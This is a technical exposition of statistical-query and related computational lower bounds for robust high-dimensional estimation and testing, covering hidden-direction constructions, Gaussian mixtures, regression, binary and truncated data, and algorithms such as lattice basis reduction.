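The hidden directions are now sparse too. Each v has k coordinates equal to 1/√k and zeros elsewhere, so the overlap of two such vectors is the number of nonzero positions they share, divided by k. If d is at least 8k², two random choices of k positions seldom share any. For any constant c between 0 and 1, there are about d^(ck^c/8) such vectors, no two of which share more than 2k^c positions. Their overlaps are therefore at most 2k^(c−1). Since A matches one moment, the correlations are roughly the squares of the overlaps, near 1/k².

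The general correlation lemma is too weak here, because the chi-squared divergence of A contains the factor exp(δ²/ε²). Diakonikolas and colleagues go back to the exact sum. The average of the Hermite polynomial Heᵢ under N(s, 1) is sⁱ, which gives

aᵢ·√(i!) = (1−ε)δⁱ + ε·(−(1−ε)δ/ε)ⁱ.

So a₁ = 0, and the other coefficients are at most (δ/ε)ⁱ/√(i!) in absolute value. With x = (δ/ε)²·|v·v′|, the correlation is at most eˣ − 1 − x, and this is at most exp(x²) − 1. Hence

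1 + |correlation of P_v and P_v′| ≤ exp((δ/ε)⁴·(v·v′)²).

For ε = δ/k^(c/4), the theorem shows that an SQ algorithm that estimates a k-sparse mean of length δ to within δ/2 needs either on the order of d^(ck^c/8) queries or a tolerance that takes about k^(2−3c) samples to simulate. As with the factor-of-two covariance problem, the lower bound on the number of samples applies only to efficient SQ algorithms.

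The k² comes from the structure of the covariance matrix. The excess variance λ = (1−ε)δ²/ε is spread over a block of k² entries, changing each by λ/k. Sampling error in a single entry is about 1/√n, so an algorithm that inspects entries one at a time needs n to be at least about k²/λ², with an extra factor of log d because it has to pick out the changed entries from d² candidates.

### Testing whether the mean is zero

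The same distribution A gives a lower bound for every algorithm, including those outside the SQ model and those with unlimited computing time. The task is to decide whether the data come from N(0, I) or from a Gaussian whose mean has length at least δ.

With clean data, testing whether the mean is zero takes far fewer samples than estimating it. The test uses the squared length of the average of n samples. If the true mean is zero, this has expectation d/n and standard deviation √(2d)/n, and a mean of length δ adds δ² to the expectation. The test works once δ² is a few times √(2d)/n, so it needs about √d/δ² samples. In 10,000 dimensions with n = 500, the squared length is close to 20 if the mean is zero, give or take 0.28, and close to 21 if the mean has length 1. The average is about 4.5 away from the true mean, so it is useless as an estimate, even though its length is enough to distinguish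 the two cases.

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* that a single corrupted sample can fool this test. In the example, an adversary who sees the data can replace one sample with a vector of ordinary length, 100, pointing in the direction of the average. This adds about 1.8 to the average's squared length, more than a true mean of length 1 would.

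Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that no test can withstand such tricks with order √d samples when ε is a fixed fraction of δ, even under Huber contamination.

1. Choose a direction v uniformly at random, then draw n samples from P_v. Let Q be the joint distribution of the n samples. If some test gives the right answer with probability 2/3 in both cases, the total variation distance between Q and n samples from N(0, I) is at least 1/3.
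2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, four times the square of this distance is at most the chi-squared divergence of Q from n samples of N(0, I).
3. Write Q² as an average over two independent random directions v and v′. For fixed v and v′ the samples are independent, so the integral is a product of n equal factors. The divergence plus 1 is therefore the average of (1 + χ)ⁿ, where χ is the correlation of P_v and P_v′.
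4. By the bound on the correlation above, this average is at most the average of exp(n·(δ/ε)⁴·(v·v′)²).
5. The overlap v·v′ behaves like a Gaussian with variance 1/d, and its even moments are no larger than that Gaussian's. The average in step 4 is therefore at most (1 − 2n(δ/ε)⁴/d)^(−1/2).
6. If n is at most d·(ε/δ)⁴/4, this is at most √2. The total variation distance is then at most √(√2 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.32, which is less than 1/3, so no such test exists.

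With ε/δ fixed, every test needs a number of samples proportional to d, but the constant is very small. For the paper's choice of ε = δ/100, step 6 gives only d/(4 × 10⁸) samples. The theorem therefore shows how the requirement grows with d, but not how many samples a test needs in practice.

Matching more moments would not raise the bound above order d. Two random directions nearly coincide with probability exponentially small in d, but for such pairs (1 + χ)ⁿ is exponentially large in n. Once n is a large enough multiple of d, these rare pairs dominate the average in step 3. They correspond to the brute-force search over directions, which succeeds with about d samples however many moments match. An SQ algorithm with a limited number of queries cannot run that search, which is why matching three moments gives a bound of order d² for efficient SQ algorithms.

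Canonne and colleagues work out how the cost of testing depends on ε and δ, up to logarithmic factors. If the adversary sees the samples first, the optimal number is the larger of √d/δ² and dε²/δ⁴. Corruption therefore makes testing more expensive once ε exceeds about δ/d^(1/4). A quadratic-time algorithm achieves this number as long as δ is at least of order ε√log(1/ε), the filter's familiar error. If the adversary has to fix the corrupted points in advance, slow algorithms can manage with fewer samples. For d = 10⁶, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give these values, ignoring constants and logarithms:

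| Task | Samples |
|---|---|
| Testing with clean data | 100,000 |
| Testing, corrupted points fixed in advance, unlimited computation | 215,000 |
| Testing, adversary sees the samples | 1,000,000 |
| Estimating the mean to within δ | 100,000,000 |

Letting the adversary see the data changes the order of the sample size for testing, but not for estimating the mean. The advantage of fixed corruptions seems to disappear for fast algorithms. Canonne and colleagues show that tests based on low-degree polynomials need about dε²/δ⁴ samples even under Huber contamination.

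Sparsity does not restore the advantage of testing over estimation. According to *Robust Testing in High-Dimensional Sparse Models* (2022), testing for a k-sparse mean at fixed ε and δ takes order k·log(ed/k) samples, where e is the base of natural logarithms. Robustly estimating the mean takes the same order. Setting k = d gives order d again.

### Testing the covariance

Contamination increases the number of samples needed by a larger factor when testing whether the covariance is the identity. With clean data, about d samples are enough to distinguish Σ = I from a Σ at Frobenius distance 1/2, although estimating Σ to that accuracy takes about d². *The Sample Complexity of Robust Covariance Testing* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) proves that under Huber contamination with any small constant ε, every algorithm needs order d² samples for the test as well.

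A single hidden direction cannot give this bound, because the brute-force search would find it with about d samples. Diakonikolas and Kane therefore hide a whole matrix. They draw a random symmetric matrix M with entries of size about 1/d and mix two Gaussians with mean zero:

0.9·N(0, I + M) + 0.1·N(0, I − 9M).

The average covariance is 0.9(I + M) + 0.1(I − 9M) = I, so the noise cancels the clean part's deviation from the identity. For two independent matrices M and M′, the leading terms in the correlation also cancel, and the remainder is of order tr(MM′)² + tr((MM′)²) + 1/d², where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace of MM′ sums about d² products of size 1/d² with random signs, so it is about 1/d. Its square is about 1/d², compared with about 1/d for the squared overlap in the test for the mean. The average of (1 + χ)ⁿ stays close to 1 until n reaches order d²,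 because M has about d² independent entries and two random choices of M are far less likely to nearly coincide than two random directions.

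## Adapting the construction to other estimation problems

The generic lower bound does not require an adversary, so it can be reused for other estimation problems. A researcher only has to supply a new A and check that P_v is a valid input for every direction v and that a correct answer would reveal v.

### Mixtures of k Gaussians

In a mixture of k Gaussians, each data point comes from one of k components with unknown weights, means and covariances. In 2017 the known algorithms for general mixtures took time of order dᵏ or more, even when the components barely overlapped. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that SQ algorithms cannot avoid this kind of growth.

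If A is a mixture of k Gaussians on the line, then P_v is a mixture of k Gaussians in d dimensions, because each component of A combines with the independent Gaussian coordinates perpendicular to v. The task is therefore to match as many moments as possible using k narrow Gaussians.

The construction starts from k single points. Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a classical method of numerical integration, replaces the average of a polynomial under N(0, 1) with a weighted sum of its values at k points. The points x₁, …, x_k are the roots of the Hermite polynomial He_k, and the weight of xᵢ is

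wᵢ = k!/(k²·He_{k−1}(xᵢ)²).

This sum is exact for every polynomial p of degree at most 2k − 1:

1. Divide p by He_k to get p = q·He_k + r, where q and r have degree at most k − 1.
2. Under N(0, 1), He_k is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. So q·He_k averages to zero, and p has the same average as r.
3. He_k is zero at all k points, so p and r have the same values there.
4. With k weights we can get the right average for every polynomial of degree at most k − 1, and the formula gives exactly these weights. The sum is therefore exact for r, and hence for p.

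The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they define a probability distribution on the k points that matches the first 2k − 1 moments of N(0, 1).

For k = 2, He₂(x) = x² − 1 has roots ±1, each with weight 2/4 = 1/2. For k = 3, He₃(x) = x³ − 3x has roots 0 and ±√3. He₂ equals −1 at 0 and 2 at ±√3, so the weights are 6/9 = 2/3 at 0 and 6/36 = 1/6 at each of ±√3. The odd moments are zero by symmetry, and the even ones are as follows.

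| Moment | N(0, 1) | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | 1 | 2·(1/6)·3 = 1 |
| Fourth | 3 | 1 | 2·(1/6)·9 = 3 |
| Sixth | 15 | 1 | 2·(1/6)·27 = 9 |

Two points match the first three Gaussian moments, and three points match the first five. With k points, the first mismatch is at order 2k, where the moment is too small by k!, because He_k² has Gaussian average k! but is zero at all k points. The gap is 3 − 1 = 2 for two points and 15 − 9 = 6 for three.

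Single points have infinite chi-squared divergence from N(0, 1), so the next step is to blur them by multiplying them by √(1 − σ²) and adding independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². This operation leaves N(0, 1) unchanged, and the moments of a sum of independent parts depend only on the moments of the parts, so the blurred distribution A still matches 2k − 1 moments. For k = 2 and σ² = 0.1, A is the two-group example used earlier. For k = 3 and the same σ², the components have means 0 and ±1.64 and standard deviation 0.32, so they hardly overlap.

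In d dimensions, the components are thin parallel layers perpendicular to v, and researchers call such mixtures parallel pancakes. For two directions in 10,000 dimensions with the typical overlap of 0.01, the pairwise correlation is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ with two layers and 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ with three. Answering a query at the matching tolerance takes about 9 × 10⁸ samples with two layers and 4 × 10¹³ with three. Each extra layer multiplies the number of samples by roughly d, up to a constant factor.

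For the formal theorem, suppose that any two components have total variation distance at least 1 − η, and that d is at least of order k⁸·log³(1/η). Every SQ algorithm that learns the mixture to a small constant error then needs either

- at least 2^Ω(d^(1/8)) queries, which is at least d^(2k), or
- a query with tolerance finer than O(d)^(−k/6).

The complexity is therefore d^Ω(k), although a brute-force search over directions needs only about d·log k samples for fixed η. (The paper's introduction gives the even smaller figure of k·log d. That cannot hold for all directions v, since for two layers in 10,000 dimensions it would be about 18 samples, and even 1,400 are too few for a reliable test in the two-group example.)

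### The role of very small weights

The two outermost quadrature points have tiny weights, about 4 × 10⁻⁶ each at k = 10 and about 10⁻¹³ each at k = 20. *Beyond Parallel Pancakes* (Buhai and Steurer, 2021) shows that the d^Ω(k) bound depends on weights this small.

Suppose A puts equal weight on k points, and let M be the largest absolute value among them. For even s < t, the average of Aˢ is at least Mˢ/k and the average of Aᵗ is at most Mᵗ. The s-th root of the first average is therefore at least k^(−1/s) times the t-th root of the second. For N(0, 1), the ratio of these roots is about √(s/t). With s near 2·ln k, this ratio falls below k^(−1/s) once t exceeds about 2.7s, so A can match only O(log k) moments of N(0, 1). For k = 1,000 the limit is about 40, whereas quadrature matches 1,999.

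Buhai and Steurer turn this observation into an algorithm. It sorts nearly all points into the right components in quasi-polynomial time when the components are well separated, their means lie on a line, and every weight is at least 1/k¹⁰⁰. *On Learning Parallel Pancakes with Mostly Uniform Weights* (2025) addresses whether polynomial time is possible, and proves an SQ lower bound that holds even for distinguishing such a mixture from N(0, I).

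Contamination brings back the original difficulty, because an adversary who controls a 1/k¹⁰⁰ fraction of the data can add the missing low-weight components. If parallel pancakes are truly hard, no algorithm that exploits large weights can tolerate even this much corruption.

### Regression with an unknown covariance

The earlier regression result assumes that x is standard Gaussian. Suppose instead that x follows N(0, Σ) with Σ unknown. As before, y is β·x plus noise, and an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the pairs (x, y). The condition number κ of Σ is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The error of an estimate is its root-mean-square error in predicting β·x on clean data.

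*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast algorithm that uses about d/ε⁴ samples and has error O(√(εκ)) when the noise has standard deviation at most 1 and εκ is at most a small constant. With about d²/ε² samples, polynomial-time algorithms achieve error of order ε·log(1/ε) for any κ. For ε = 0.01 and κ = 25, the two errors are about 0.5 and 0.05, ignoring constants.

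Adil and colleagues also prove that this loss is unavoidable for SQ algorithms that use far fewer than d² samples. An SQ algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a query that takes about d²/(√κ·e^O(1/ε)) samples to simulate to achieve an error of smaller order than √(εκ).

The hidden-direction distribution appears once we fix the value of y. Let x have variance 1/κ along v and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction. Let β = c√ε·κ·v for a small constant c, and choose the noise so that y has variance 1. Among the clean pairs with a given y, x is standard Gaussian perpendicular to v and follows

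N(c√ε·y, 1/κ − c²ε)

along v. For each y the adversary adds noise that turns this into a distribution A_y with the same first three moments as N(0, 1). Near y = 0, noise making up a fraction ε is enough. For larger |y|, the ratio of noise to clean data is at most 9c²ε·y². Since y² averages 1, the total corruption is still of order ε. The correlation lemma applies at each y, and averaging over y gives the correlation for the pairs.

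The barrier √(εκ) comes from the distance between the solutions. For two nearly perpendicular directions, the vectors β are about 1.4·c√ε·κ apart. Because x varies little along v, an estimate with prediction error ρ can differ from β by up to √κ·ρ. A single estimate can therefore have prediction error ρ for both directions only if ρ is at least of order √(εκ).

Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart used this method in 2019 for constant κ, where the barrier is √ε. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) conditions on y in the same way, in a model where the adversary corrupts only the responses. The distribution of x given y still has a single hidden direction, as long as the contamination depends on x only through β·x.

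### Binary data

Binary strings have no directions to rotate, so in their 2022 paper on discrete distributions, Diakonikolas and colleagues hide a subset of the coordinates instead. They choose a set S of r of the d coordinates. The coordinates outside S are independent fair coin tosses. The number of ones inside S follows a distribution A on 0, 1, …, r, and all arrangements with the same number of ones are equally likely.

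The reference distribution is now d fair coins, and A has to match the moments of Bin(r, 1/2), the number of heads in r fair tosses. If it matches m of them, the pairwise correlation for two sets S and S′ is at most

(|S ∩ S′|/r)^(m+1) · χ²(A, Bin(r, 1/2)).

The fraction of coordinates that two sets have in common replaces the overlap v·v′. If d is a little above r^(5/4), there are 2^Ω(√r) sets of size r, any two of which share fewer than r^(3/4) coordinates.

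The lower bound for the mean of a binary product distribution uses a distribution in which each of the r coordinates in S equals 1 with probability 1/2 + δ/√r. This shifts the mean vector by a distance δ. The adversary hides the shift by adding a polynomial correction to the distribution of the number of ones, on an interval around r/2. The correction is now defined on integers, and the proof shows that this changes little when r is large compared with log³(1/δ). The corruption is O(δm²/√log(1/δ)), as in the Gaussian case, which gives the barrier ε√log(1/ε).

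The same paper treats Ising models, in which coordinates with values ±1 influence one another. The probability of x is proportional to exp(Σ θᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ), summed over pairs of coordinates. The theorem concerns weak, non-negative interactions θᵢⱼ. Setting θᵢⱼ = δ/r for all pairs within S leaves every mean at zero but raises the variance of the sum over S by a factor of about 1 + δ. This change resembles the hidden error in a Gaussian's variance, and the barrier is again an error of ε·log(1/ε), here in total variation distance, which a known polynomial-time algorithm achieves.

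### Truncated Gaussians

In the truncation model, no amount of data determines μ accurately if the unknown set of visible points can be arbitrarily complicated. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues show in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Learning Truncated Gaussians* (2024) that the problem is hard for SQ algorithms even when the set is simple.

Their sets contain at least a constant share of the Gaussian mass, leave out at most m² rectangular boxes, and have bounded Gaussian surface area, which measures how much Gaussian mass lies close to a set's boundary. Polynomially many samples are enough in principle. But for accuracy δ and m up to a small multiple of δ^(−0.15), an SQ algorithm needs either 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or a tolerance of d^(−Ω(m)). The complexity is thus of the form d^(poly(1/δ)), and an algorithm from 2019 achieves the same form.

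A one-dimensional A would not meet these conditions. One can restrict N(δ, 1) to a union of about m intervals so that m moments match N(0, 1), but in d dimensions each endpoint becomes a hyperplane. One hyperplane near the centre has surface area of about 0.4, so the total grows roughly in proportion to m.

Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore hide a plane instead of a line. In this plane the untruncated data follow a Gaussian with mean (δ, 0), and the truncation removes the points (x, y) with x in T and y in U. Both T and U are unions of about m intervals:

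- U has Gaussian mass √δ, and removing it from N(0, 1) does not change the first m moments.
- T has mass at most δ^0.3. If N(δ, 1) loses a fraction √δ of its density on T, the first m moments of what remains match those of N(0, 1).

When x lies in T, a fraction √δ of the points is missing, but the first m moments of y stay the same. The joint moments are therefore products of Gaussian moments. The missing region consists of at most m² rectangles, each with a boundary of order at most δ^0.3, so their total boundary is at most a constant for m up to order δ^(−0.15).

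To build U, the proof cuts the line into tiny cells and takes the same fraction √δ of each. This produces far too many intervals. But when there are more endpoints than moments, we can move the endpoints without changing the moments until two endpoints meet or one goes to infinity. Repeating this reduces the number of intervals to about m.

*Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) reuses the polynomial correction and quadrature to prove lower bounds for learning classifiers. One of its distributions removes a small Gaussian tail and adjusts the density on a central interval to restore the moments. Another uses the quadrature distribution, which can match on the order of m moments while placing mass of order 1/√m at zero. The classifier to be learned marks a thin slab around the hidden hyperplane v·x = 0. Gaussian training data almost never fall in this slab,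 but data from the quadrature distribution often do.

### How an adaptation fails

An adaptation can fail because P_v is not a valid input, as with the one-dimensional truncation. It also fails this way for spherical mixtures, whose components all have identity covariance. Along v, such a mixture combines Gaussians of variance 1 with different means, so its total variance exceeds 1 and it cannot match even the second moment of N(0, 1). The d^Ω(k) bound therefore does not apply to spherical mixtures, and faster algorithms for them exist.

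The chi-squared divergence is hard to control in the regression problem with large κ. The clean data have almost no variance along v, so a fraction ε of noise must supply nearly all of it. A single noise component of variance 1/ε would do this but make the divergence infinite. Adil and colleagues instead use noise components of bounded variance with means up to order 1/√ε from zero. The divergence is then finite but contains the factor e^O(1/ε), so the bound is useful only when ε is at least of order 1/log d. They considered the newer SQ bounds that do not need a finite divergence, but these appeared too weak to establish a threshold near d² samples.

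The solutions for different directions may also be too close together. In the two-layer mixture with σ² = 0.1, N(0, I) is within total variation distance 0.41 of every P_v, so an algorithm allowed that much error doesn't need to find v. Reducing σ² to 0.01 raises the distance to 0.76 but also raises the chi-squared divergence from 0.84 to 4.8. For k layers, Diakonikolas and colleagues choose σ² of order 1/(k²·log²(k + 1/η)), which separates the solutions while keeping the divergence at most exponential in k. At σ² = 0, the 2024 SQ bound still applies, but lattice algorithms outside the SQ model can find v quickly.

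## What the bound says about algorithms of other kinds

The SQ lower bound does not cover methods that compare samples with one another or exploit exact arithmetic in the data. Since 2017, researchers have proved similar bounds for several other classes of algorithms and found fast algorithms for some hidden-direction problems that no efficient SQ algorithm can solve. These results bear on robust mean estimation if they apply to the distribution A built for the mean, whose density is very close to a Gaussian's.

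### Low-degree polynomial tests

A low-degree test decides whether n samples come from N(0, I) or from P_v for a random v by evaluating a polynomial p in all nd of their coordinates. Brennan and colleagues call p a good distinguisher if its averages in the two cases differ by more than its standard deviation under N(0, I). Evaluating a polynomial of degree k takes time (nd)^O(k), so the degree measures computational effort. Researchers usually treat degrees up to about log d as feasible. Most spectral and moment methods amount to evaluating such polynomials.

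Unlike a statistical query, a polynomial can combine several samples. For example, the squared length of the sample average, which tests whether the mean is zero when the data are clean, adds up the inner products xᵢ·xⱼ over all pairs of samples.

This freedom gains little here. Let χ be the pairwise correlation of P_v and P_v′ for two random directions v and v′. Brennan and colleagues work out the best possible ratio of mean difference to standard deviation for functions whose terms each involve at most k samples, which include all polynomials of degree k. The square of this ratio is

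n·E[χ] + binom(n, 2)·E[χ²] + … + binom(n, k)·E[χᵏ].

The t-th term is the contribution from functions of t samples at a time. The samples are independent once v is fixed, so the correlation for t samples is χᵗ. By the correlation lemma, χ is typically at most of order d^(−(m+1)/2)·χ²(A, N(0, 1)), so every term stays small while n is well below d^((m+1)/2)/χ²(A, N(0, 1)). Diakonikolas and colleagues state formally in their 2025 paper on threshold tests that, for n up to about d^((m+1)(1/2−c))/χ²(A, N(0, 1)), no polynomial of degree below d^(c/4) is a good distinguisher.

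The distribution A used for the mean has a finite, very small chi-squared divergence, so the bound covers robust mean estimation under total-variation contamination. For example, take d = 10,000, δ = 10⁻¹² and the A that matches three moments. This A deviates from N(0, 1) mainly in the fifth moment. Functions of single samples give almost no information, because (v·v′)⁵ averages to zero over random directions. The term for pairs reaches 1 at about 5 × 10³⁰ samples, and the term for groups of ten at about 3 × 10²⁹. Even without contamination, estimating the mean to within δ takes about 10²⁸ samples. The barrier therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by a factor between 30 and 500 in this dimension, and the factor grows like d^(3/2).

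### The near-equivalence with statistical queries

Brennan and colleagues show that the two models agree for a wide range of testing problems. Their theorem has two directions.

- If an SQ algorithm solves a "nice" problem with far fewer than 2^(k/2) queries to VSTAT(n/3), then some polynomial of degree at most k² is a good distinguisher with 4nk samples.
- If a polynomial of degree k is a good distinguisher with n samples, then the statistical dimension of the problem is small, roughly 2^O(k).

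The second direction is about how to prove SQ lower bounds and does not give an SQ algorithm. For some random constraint satisfaction problems, efficient SQ algorithms need polynomially more samples than the statistical dimension suggests.

A problem is "nice" if functions of k samples that contain only components of degree above k in every sample barely help tell the two cases apart. This condition excludes the planted clique problem, where a single query about the whole graph succeeds but low-degree polynomials fail. Noise usually makes a problem nice, because replacing a small share of each sample's coordinates with fresh random values shrinks the high-degree components much more than the low-degree ones.

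The theorem loses only a factor of about 4k in the number of samples. A direct simulation, which turns each term of the polynomial into a query, would change that number by a polynomial factor and ruin the comparison, because the gaps in question are also polynomial. For the mean, we need only the implication that low-degree polynomials fail if the statistical dimension is large, and its proof does not use niceness.

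### Sum-of-squares programs

Sum-of-squares algorithms solve semidefinite programs, which statistical queries and low-degree polynomials do not capture in general. In their 2024 sum-of-squares paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues study a program for finding the hidden direction v. Its unknowns are the coordinates of v, which must satisfy vᵢ² = 1/d. For each Hermite polynomial Heⱼ up to a given degree, the average of Heⱼ(v·x) over the data must be within about 1/√n of the average of Heⱼ under A.

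Solving these equations exactly is too hard, so the program relaxes them. It searches for a table that assigns a number to every polynomial in v of degree at most k, as if each number were the polynomial's average over possible solutions, rather than for the vector v itself. The table must be linear, satisfy the constraints and give every square a non-negative value. If no such table exists, the data provably contain no hidden direction of this kind.

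Suppose A matches m moments and satisfies mild bounds on its higher moments. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, with fewer than d^((1−c)(m+1)/2) samples from N(0, I), a valid table exists with high probability even though there is no hidden direction, so the program cannot distinguish the two cases. The result holds for every degree of smaller order than √(c·log d/log log d). This sample bound is nearly optimal, since a spectral algorithm succeeds with about d^((m+1)/2) samples.

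The proof builds the table by pseudo-calibration. Each entry is a low-degree polynomial in the data, chosen so that low-degree tests cannot distinguish it from the true value in data that contain a hidden direction. The difficult step is showing that squares receive non-negative values. In earlier proofs of this type, a constant matrix dominated the calculation. Here a family of data-dependent matrices is equally large, and the proof controls their products by reducing them to identities for multiplying Hermite polynomials.

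The degree in this theorem grows very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, √(log d/log log d) is about 2 for d = 10⁶ and about 6 for d = 10¹⁰⁰. A program of degree k has d^O(k) entries, so the theorem excludes polynomial time as d grows, but by a much smaller margin than the low-degree bound, which holds for degrees up to a power of d.

A corollary in the paper shows that, for the mean under total-variation contamination, an error of order ε√log(1/ε)/m² requires about d^((m+1)/2) samples, where m is the number of matched moments. The corollary takes m to be √log(1/ε), but the construction behind it matches only about log^(1/4)(1/ε) moments, as in the SQ theorem. The corollary also keeps ε fixed while d grows. Even with these limits, it rules out a sum-of-squares program of this type that reaches error O(ε) with a number of samples polynomial in d and 1/ε. The sample count of such a program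 would grow with d at most as d^q, with the same q for every ε, which contradicts the bound when ε is small enough that (m+1)/2 exceeds q and d is large.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem does not cover programs with extra unknowns that mark each sample as clean or corrupted. Sum-of-squares algorithms for robust estimation usually have these unknowns, so the proved bound does not apply to the algorithms people actually use for this problem. Diakonikolas and colleagues note this gap but expect the extra unknowns to add little power.

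### Polynomial threshold tests

A polynomial threshold test reports a hidden direction whenever p(x₁, …, xₙ) is at least zero. Like a low-degree test, it uses a polynomial, but it only needs the sign of p to be right most of the time. This is weaker than the condition for a low-degree test, which needs the gap between the averages of p to be large compared with the standard deviation of p. A few rare, huge values of p can make that condition fail.

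The 2025 paper on these tests gives a one-dimensional example of the difference. Suppose a number is 0 with probability 0.99 in the first case and 0.001 with probability 0.99 in the second, and is otherwise a draw from N(0, 1). Comparing the number with 0.0005 gives the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. But the averages differ by only 0.00099, which is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.1 that the rare Gaussian draws produce. Polynomials of higher, but still low, degree also fail if the two points are close enough.

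Diakonikolas and colleagues prove the first nontrivial lower bound for threshold tests. Their theorem assumes nothing about A except that it matches m moments, where m is even. If n is below d^((1/4−c)m), any threshold test whose degree is below a small power of d accepts the two kinds of data with probabilities that differ by at most 0.11.

The proof replaces the n Gaussian samples with samples from P_v one at a time and bounds the effect of each replacement. Because the sign function jumps at zero, the proof swaps it for a smooth approximation and expands this in powers of the sample's coordinate along v, the only coordinate whose distribution changes. The low powers have nearly the same averages under both distributions because the moments match. The higher powers have small coefficients because a polynomial of low degree seldom varies sharply along a random direction. Each replacement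 changes the acceptance probability by at most about d^(−m/4), so fewer than d^(m/4) replacements change it little in total.

A corollary covers the mean under total-variation contamination. For error ε√log(1/ε)/m², a polynomial threshold test needs either about d^(m/4) samples or degree d^Ω(1). For error O(ε), the number of samples is again d^Ω(log^(1/4)(1/ε)), but the exponent is about half that of the other bounds.

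That difference matters when m is small. The next table uses the exact corruptions for δ = 10⁻³⁰, so the contamination rate is around 10⁻³¹. It treats the even moments as matched, since they contribute only terms of order δ². The sample sizes show the dependence on d and omit arbitrarily small losses in the exponent.

| Matched moments | Applies to errors below | SQ (per query), low-degree and sum-of-squares | Polynomial threshold |
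|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11ε | d^(3/2) | d^(1/2) |
| 4 | 4.5ε | d^(5/2) | d |
| 6 | 2.9ε | d^(7/2) | d^(3/2) |

Estimating the mean takes order d samples in any case, so the threshold bound adds nothing until m reaches 6. Even at this contamination rate, the bound then applies only to errors between 2.5ε and 2.9ε, and no estimator can achieve an error below 2.5ε.

The bounds for the four classes agree, but they are not independent evidence, since all of them come from matched moments and a random direction. A sum-of-squares bound proved by pseudo-calibration also implies a low-degree bound, and the low-degree and SQ bounds depend on the same correlations. The agreement does show that comparing samples, choosing a better threshold or solving this convex program does not avoid the difficulty.

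### A test for rare, distant points

The exponent m/4 in the threshold bound cannot be improved if the bound is to hold for every A. Diakonikolas and colleagues construct an A that equals a Gaussian with a polynomial correction on [−1, 1], plus a point mass at a distance R slightly larger than d^(1/4). The point mass has weight R^(−m), up to a factor polynomial in m, and the first m moments of A still match the Gaussian's.

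The test detects this A by looking for a single unusually long sample. Under N(0, I), the squared length of a sample has a standard deviation of about √(2d), and a sample from the point mass has an extra R² in its squared length. With d = 10,000 and R = 30, the standard deviation is 141 and the extra term is 900. About d^(m/4) samples are likely to include such a point, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on m. Summing high powers of ‖xᵢ‖² − d turns the search into a polynomial, because the longest sample dominates the sum.

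An SQ algorithm needs a tolerance τ of about d^(−m/4) for this A. At the usual rate of 1/τ² samples per answer, that suggests d^(m/2) samples, the square of the number the test uses. This discrepancy comes from the conversion rate and does not show that the test is outside the SQ model. The test relies on one rare event, and VSTAT answers queries about rare events more accurately than STAT. If the event has probability p under P_v and negligible probability under N(0, I), then VSTAT(10/p) returns at least 0.68p under P_v and at most about 0.1p under N(0, I). One VSTAT query can therefore distinguish the two distributions with about as many samples as the test uses.

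The distribution A used for the mean has no such rare event. With δ = 10⁻¹² and three matched moments, its density differs from that of N(δ, 1) by less than one part in a million at every point. Every event, however rare, therefore has almost the same probability under P_v as under the clean Gaussian N(δv, I). Diakonikolas and colleagues leave open whether the exponent for threshold tests rises from m/4 towards m/2 when A has a small chi-squared divergence.

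### Gaussian elimination

Other algorithms beat the SQ bound by a much wider margin. The oldest is Gaussian elimination, which solves the earlier bit-string problem, where every sample has an odd number of ones inside a hidden set S. The distributions for different sets are uncorrelated, so with b bits and tolerance τ an SQ algorithm needs about 2ᵇτ² queries, or about 10²⁶ for b = 100 and τ = 0.01.

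But each sample also gives a linear equation modulo 2. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. Then the sum of xᵢsᵢ is odd for every sample x. Slightly more than b samples usually determine all the sᵢ, and Gaussian elimination finds them in about b³ steps. This method adds equations from different samples together, which can't be done using only averages over single samples.

It also needs the equations to be correct. If 1% of the strings have the wrong parity, the probability that 1,000 of them are all correct is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, and it shrinks exponentially as b grows. But this noise hardly changes the correlations.

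### Lattice basis reduction

The same kind of exception exists for hidden directions. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds v from 2d samples when A is discrete or extremely close to discrete, however many moments A matches. Diakonikolas and colleagues later proved the SQ bound for discrete A, so no efficient SQ algorithm can do the same.

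The simplest case is an A that takes only integer values.

1. Draw d + 1 samples. Vectors in d dimensions cannot all be independent when there are d + 1 of them, so they satisfy a relation c₁x₁ + … + c_{d+1}x_{d+1} = 0. We can compute the coefficients from the data without knowing v.
2. Take the inner product of this relation with v. The numbers nᵢ = v·xᵢ are unknown integers, and they satisfy c₁n₁ + … + c_{d+1}n_{d+1} = 0.
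3. The coefficients cᵢ are real numbers with no special structure, so up to a common multiple only one set of integers is likely to fit exactly. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which looks for short vectors in a lattice, finds it.
4. Solve the linear equations v·xᵢ = nᵢ for v.

For example, let d = 2 and let w be the direction perpendicular to v. Suppose the samples are x₁ = v + 0.3w, x₂ = 2v − 0.5w and x₃ = −v + 0.7w. We can find the relation 0.9x₁ − x₂ − 1.1x₃ = 0 from their coordinates in any axes. The smallest integers, not all zero, that satisfy 0.9n₁ − n₂ − 1.1n₃ = 0 are 1, 2 and −1, up to sign. These are the samples' hidden coordinates along v.

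If the values of A are only close to integers, the sum in step 2 is close to zero instead of exactly zero, and the algorithm looks for small integers that make the sum unusually small. LLL may return a vector longer than the shortest one by a factor exponential in d, and there are about 2^(d²) integer vectors of that length. With d + 1 samples, some of these would make the sum just as small by accident unless the values of A were within about 2^(−d²) of integers. Diakonikolas and Kane therefore use 2d samples, which give d relations. An accidental fit to all of them is much less likely, so the algorithm can tolerate an error of about 2^(−d), up to constants in the exponent.

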